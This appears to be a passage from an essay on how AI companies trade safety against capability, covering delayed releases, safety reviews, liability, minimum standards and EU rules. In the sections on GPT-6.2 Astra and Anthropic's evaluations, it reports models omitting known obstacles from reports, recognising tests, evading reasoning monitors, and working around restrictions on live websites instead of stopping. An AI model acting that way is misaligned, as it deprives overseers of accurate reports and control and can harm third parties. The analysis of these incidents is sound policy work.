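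The delay also cost OpenAI less because it could still sell GPT-6 Astra and two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, which it released before GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on November 17. The Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) counted 75 days between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the October model, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade. For every $1 billion a year that the upgrade would have added to OpenAI's revenue, the delay cost $47 million to $129 million.

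Nobody has published how much revenue GPT-6.1 Astra would have added to that from the models already on sale, which is the figure needed for that calculation. There is also no good evidence of how many customers rivals gained. Ramp's figures, which showed Anthropic overtaking OpenAI among American businesses, end in July. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in Epoch AI's November test of office work, but the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra might have lost to it too.

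The timing gave OpenAI other reasons to cancel. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, former researchers had issued public warnings, and some staff had resigned. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning, and a visible sacrifice supports that argument. The safety concerns could still have been real, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the cancellation before OpenAI confirmed it, but the test results behind the decision come only from the company.

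### What OpenAI accepted in GPT-6.2

The replacement was not clearly safer than what OpenAI already sold. According to the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

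OpenAI may therefore have required the new model to be roughly as safe as the old one, rather than to meet a fixed standard. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because the tests are likely to become more misleading over time and the challenge harder. OpenAI applied stronger safeguards around the model than before. Outsiders can't easily judge whether those make up for the difference, since the safeguards have to work against a model that was harder to monitor in OpenAI's own tests.

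The release also fits the idea that the steepest gains are now in particular jobs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised professional documents, coding and lower costs, all of which businesses already pay for. An improvement in any of them could move some customers over a threshold, but the early complaints about judgement suggest that others did not cross one.

### Anthropic's safety margin

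Anthropic made a sacrifice less visible to customers when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It reported on October 9, 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended access even though it called the effects minimal.

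The suspension doesn't make Claude weaker for its users, so the slope of the value curve doesn't directly affect how much Anthropic gives up. The slope matters only if testing takes longer and delays a release, and outsiders can't see whether that has happened. The suspension also avoids the harm that tests on the live web can do to site owners, but testing on imitation sites may miss faults that then reach customers. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it had a reason to reassure investors.

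That month METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented one.

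A developer gives up nothing for a margin of that kind. The margin also shrinks with every improvement in the product, so Anthropic would have to replace it with safeguards that require sacrifices just as its models become more valuable. METR was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and after seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, it thought the monitoring was weaker than it looked.

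METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal report and described the review as fairly light. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though METR says Anthropic removed none and that no conclusions changed. Allowing the review was itself a small sacrifice, and the public would know much less about the monitoring without the review.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the danger that AI will speed up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had revised that threshold, along with the one for biological and chemical weapons, since its previous report.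 A revision may correct a badly set threshold, but it also means that the company decides where to set a threshold its own product is approaching.

### Shorter tests and conditional promises

Reports of hurried safety work come mostly from people inside the companies. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. If OpenAI chose the date to beat Google's event, that would suggest it valued being ahead. It would be little evidence of whether GPT-4o was near a usability threshold, since a company with an ordinary product also wants publicity.

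In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers were getting days to examine new OpenAI models, down from months. OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient. Its policy update that month describes a growing set of automated tests designed to keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower studies by experts. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, so fewer days of testing don't by themselves show that testing got weaker. But an expert with more time might notice a kind of failure that nobody had written a test for.

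The same update made OpenAI's commitments depend partly on its competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must first say so publicly. This clause allows for the competitive pressure that the race models describe. It could keep a careful company from losing customers to a careless one with no gain in safety. It could also let each company use the other's conduct to justify weakening its own safeguards.

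OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* generally forbids releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends what is sufficient, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. At the higher "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards during development. OpenAI suspected on August 7, 2026 that its model Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, and confirmed it on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. It started selling the model two days later, at first to a limited group of organisations.

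Those dates fit equally well with a company that spent August building the safeguards it had promised and one that had a launch date and finished the paperwork in time. The government had already shown that it could slow a release. In June, it asked OpenAI to introduce GPT-5.6 gradually and to clear access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). A delay of that kind shows what a company gives up under pressure rather than what it would give up voluntarily.

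According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that pausing its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that a developer that holds back alone falls behind. It wants all developers to prove that their safeguards work before they exceed agreed levels of capability. OpenAI is the only source for the size of its loss, and its proposal would also bind its rivals. The proposal doesn't specify where the first level should be or how a developer would pass the check.

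## How liability and minimum standards change the trade

At a capability of 91, the refund company refused a safeguard that would have cost it $46 million and prevented an average of $60 million of harm a year, because other people bore most of the harm. Lawmakers can change that calculation by making the company pay for more of the harm, or by forbidding it to sell the agent without the safeguard.

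### Making the firm pay for the harm

In a comment under *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth argues that once people know a field has many rare dangers, they tend to introduce regulation or liability, which turns a tail of risk into a tail of economic value. A driverless-car company that has to compensate every victim earns more by preventing the last few kinds of crash, so its value curve reflects those crashes. Wentworth adds that if even one in a hundred bugs at Google or Microsoft had killed somebody, lawsuits would have closed those companies years ago.

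The law professor Gabriel Weil makes a similar argument about AI in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Training and deploying advanced systems puts third parties at risk, and Weil wants to make developers pay for that risk through tort law, which lets people sue for harm done to them.

If the refund company had to pay for all $400 million of harm from an accident, the safeguard would save it $60 million a year. It would then adopt the safeguard at every capability, because the safeguard never reduces its income by more than about $46 million. Partial liability may not change the company's decision. At a capability of 91, it adopts the safeguard only if it expects an accident to cost it more than $308 million, about three-quarters of the harm.

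The company's choice also depends on whether the law requires fault. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution. *Mistakes Misunderstandings and Misalignments* gives the example of someone who could prevent an expected harm of 10 by spending 7, and who is negligent if they don't, because the precaution costs less than the expected harm.

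By that test, the refund company is negligent if it refuses to give up $46 million to prevent $60 million of harm. But if an accident caused only $200 million of harm, the safeguard would prevent $30 million a year, and the company could refuse it and owe nothing. A steep value curve can therefore give a firm a legal defence if the court counts lost income as a cost of the precaution. Under strict liability, the company would still refuse this safeguard, but it would have to compensate the victims, which gives it a reason to look for a cheaper one.

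### Harm that liability misses

Wentworth names three cases in which risk and value stay separate: when a product's rare cases are valuable but not dangerous, when the danger is unknown, and when liability law is bad. Even good liability law works poorly when the harm exceeds what the firm owns, when victims can't trace it, or when it appears years later. The table shows how each problem affects the refund company, which would adopt the safeguard at 91 only if doing so saved it more than $46 million a year.

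| What the company expects to pay | Cost of an accident to the company | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| All the harm, immediately | $400 million | $60 million |
| Everything it owns, and no more | $150 million | $22.5 million |
| Half the harm, because half the claims fail for lack of proof | $200 million | $30 million |
| All the harm, but 20 years later | $59 million in today's money | $9 million |

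A company that owns $150 million has no more to lose from a $4 billion disaster than from a $400 million one. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* recommends combining liability with regulation and risk-based taxes. Suppose the government taxed the refund company each year on the expected harm it couldn't pay for. A $400 million disaster would leave $250 million unpaid, so the tax would be $50 million without the safeguard and $12.5 million with it. The tax saving of $37.5 million, added to the $22.5 million in the table, brings the total back to $60 million. But the government would have to estimate the chance of an accident that may never have happened before.

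Compulsory insurance could have the same effect if insurers charged careless companies more. However, an insured company has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines how insurers try to overcome this problem and how their success depends on factors including the type of policyholder and the type of risk.

Harm is especially hard to trace to software. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that victims often struggle to prove that an intangible product caused a physical injury, and that lawyers have no clear standard of care for software developers. Developers also disclaim liability in their customer contracts.

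Lawyers use "long-tail" for harm that appears many years after the conduct that caused it, whereas Wentworth uses it for rare events. The standard examples in *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution* are asbestos and hazardous waste that seeps into groundwater. By the time victims of such harm sue, the company may have closed and its managers retired. Even a company that is sure to survive will discount a payment due far in the future. At 10 percent a year, $400 million due in 20 years is worth about $59 million today.

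### Making safety part of the threshold

A minimum standard applies before anyone is hurt, so it works even if the company could never pay for the harm. Suppose a regulator refuses to license refund agents that lack the safeguard. An agent without it earns nothing, however capable it is, just as Cruise's cars earned nothing without a permit. At 91, the company adopts the safeguard because doing so lets it earn $27 million instead of nothing.

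This standard hardly delays the launch. The capability at which the company first covers its accident costs rises only from about 87.6 to 88.1, because the safeguard makes accidents rarer. The standard is much more expensive for a company already on the steep part of the curve. At a capability of 91, it reduces yearly profit by about $40 million, which gives the company a strong reason to lobby against it.

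The company also has little reason to do more than the standard requires. If, as before, each point of capability it gives up halves the chance of an accident, and the regulator allows a yearly risk of at most 5 percent, the company must give up two points. At 91, giving up a third would cost it $15 million in income and save only $1 million on accidents, so it stops at two. Any company between about 88 and 96 would make the same choice. A company goes further than the law requires only above 96, where performance is worth little enough to justify giving up more.

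Firms with very different products therefore end up at the minimum, or just above it if inspections are imprecise. At 91, giving up another tenth of a point costs the company about $1.8 million after savings on accidents. Failing the inspection would cost it $25 million, so giving up the extra tenth is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of failing by more than about seven percentage points. A regulator who sets the minimum too low can't count on companies near their usability threshold to make up the difference.

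### A rule for one firm or for all

When two evenly matched companies shared a $100 million market, adopting the safeguard alone cost a company $32 million of yearly profit. A rule requiring both to adopt it would leave each $6 million better off, because accidents would become rarer and neither company would fall behind. Gan's common rule for AI labs relies on the same effect.

That market was past its usability threshold, so total spending stayed the same when both agents became slightly worse. Suppose instead that both companies are at 91, where the market is worth $73 million, and that the better agent determines shops' total spending. A company that adopts the safeguard alone loses about $22 million of profit. If both adopt it, each loses about $17 million, because many shops stop buying.

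A minimum standard that applies to every firm removes the loss from falling behind competitors, but not the loss from selling a less useful product. It should therefore meet less resistance in a mature industry than in one just reaching its capability threshold, where a small loss of capability makes a product much less useful. The standard also has to cover every serious competitor, since a firm outside the regulator's reach could take customers from those that comply.

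### How a weak standard can make a product less safe

Most AI products pass through at least two companies. A developer builds a general model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular job, such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

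In their model, the regulator first announces any minimum standards, and the two companies agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then builds the model to a safety level d, and the specialist raises it to a final level f. Safer products earn more, but each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. With an even split and the simplest numbers,

developer's profit = f/2 − d²

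specialist's profit = f/2 − (f − d)².

Without a standard, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever safety level it receives. The developer knows that any safety it leaves out will be missing from the final product and will reduce its revenue. It builds the model to 0.25, and the specialist brings it to 0.50.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, just below the level the companies would have chosen without the rule. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist can no longer stop at 0.25. It has to do all the work itself or leave the market. It stays because it can still make a tiny profit.

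| | No standard | Specialist must reach 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety built in by the developer | 0.25 | 0 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 |

The developer earns more because the law forces the specialist to do the work that the developer has stopped doing. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, by as much as a quarter. A weaker standard changes nothing, and one above 0.50 can't make the product less safe than before. Laufer and colleagues also consider a version in which the companies bargain over how to split the revenue after learning the standard. There, the developer takes 88 percent of the revenue, the specialist's profit falls to zero, and final safety is again 0.49.

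The paper proves that some weak standard will backfire whenever costs have this form and both companies receive a share of the revenue. The effect appears whether the companies choose only safety or both safety and performance, so it doesn't depend on safety reducing performance. However, revenue in the model rises in a straight line, so the paper doesn't show what would happen near a usability threshold.

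Standards for both companies can make everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. An informal promise wouldn't achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by adding only 0.25 to the developer's work. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to ask for regulation that holds their partners to the agreement.

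### Why Tsoy's model does not backfire

Tsoy studies a similar supply chain and finds that a minimum standard never reduces safety. The provider of the general model first decides how much safety data to collect. It then negotiates a fee with each firm that uses the model, the firms add safety data of their own, and finally they compete for customers. If the provider collects n units of data and a firm adds k, the firm's total is

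k + n^ρ,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 because general data are less useful than data from the firm's own job.

Each firm aims for a fixed total level of safety. Suppose that total is 100 and ρ is one half, so the provider's units are worth their square root to the firm. If the provider collects 900 units, they are worth 30, and the firm adds 70. If the provider collects only 100, they are worth 10, and the firm adds 90. The final product is equally safe in both cases.

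The two papers disagree mainly because their firms behave differently before any standard applies. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a specialist normally adds a fixed amount. A standard makes it aim for a fixed total instead, which lets the developer do less without losing revenue. Tsoy's firms already aim for a fixed total. If that total is 100, a standard of 90 changes nothing, and a standard of 110 makes them add more.

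The responses differ because the papers make different assumptions about costs and benefits. Tsoy assumes that each extra unit of data costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the last, so a firm stops at the same total wherever it starts. In the other paper, each extra unit of safety earns the same but costs the specialist more than the last, so the specialist does the same amount of work wherever it starts. The timing of payment also matters. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after collecting its data, so it receives less if it leaves more work to the firms, whereas the developer in the other model has already settled its share.

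The assumption that safety data never make the model less useful matters less to the disagreement. Backfiring can occur even if the assumption holds, but dropping it could weaken Tsoy's result. If safety training damages performance more when the firm adds it at the end than when the provider builds it in, a firm near its usability threshold might not make up for everything the provider left out. The assumption also means that a strict standard costs a firm money but never moves its product down the value curve.

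Competition raises the amount of data each firm aims for, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. If five firms sell products with a similarity of 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, and accident costs fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data, each firm aims for about 1.9 times as much data as would maximise the industry's total profit. Adding more firms still lowers each firm's target, because each sells less.

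The provider keeps only part of what its data save the firms, so it can collect far too little. If ρ is one half, and the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. This wastes money but doesn't reduce safety as long as the firms make up the difference. If only the provider collects data, customers get a less safe product.

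In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider doesn't affect safety, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. Raising the total that companies must pay for accidents usually increases safety investment. But if better data can't prevent most of the accidents, the extra liability mainly shrinks the business, which leaves less reason to invest.

Neither model includes cheating. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for firms that don't comply.

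### European rules in December 2026

The European Union is about to extend strict liability to software. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put a new directive on defective products into national law (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). The directive covers AI systems, and makers can be liable for faulty updates or for failing to supply security updates while they control the software (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Germany's parliament passed its version in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). As of December 4, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament.

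The directive makes it easier to link harm to a product. According to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*, courts will presume that a product is defective if it breaks safety requirements or fails in normal use. If the damage is typical of the defect, they will also presume that the defect caused it. Liability normally ends ten years after a product goes on the market, but lasts 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge. Product Law Perspective (2026) advises companies to consider the longer period when they buy insurance and decide how long to keep records.

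However, the directive would do little about the refund company's accidents. A firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. Consumers can claim for lost data, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). The directive also can't make a company pay more than it owns.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. One Green member wants the rules to also cover testing and development. That would matter for accidents like the Hugging Face breach, which involved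 an unreleased OpenAI model.

The AI Act sets minimum standards, and European and national authorities began enforcing it on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). But lawmakers have postponed its main duties for high-risk uses, such as risk management and human oversight. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for others, according to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

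For now, developers of the most powerful general models have safety duties, while many companies that adapt those models do not have theirs yet. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the reverse arrangement backfires. But the duties leave developers a lot of discretion. The code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the Act requires them to give their risk staff appropriate money, people and computing power, according to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report for the Commission. Until regulators decide how much is "appropriate", a developer near a valuable threshold has a reason to choose a low figure.
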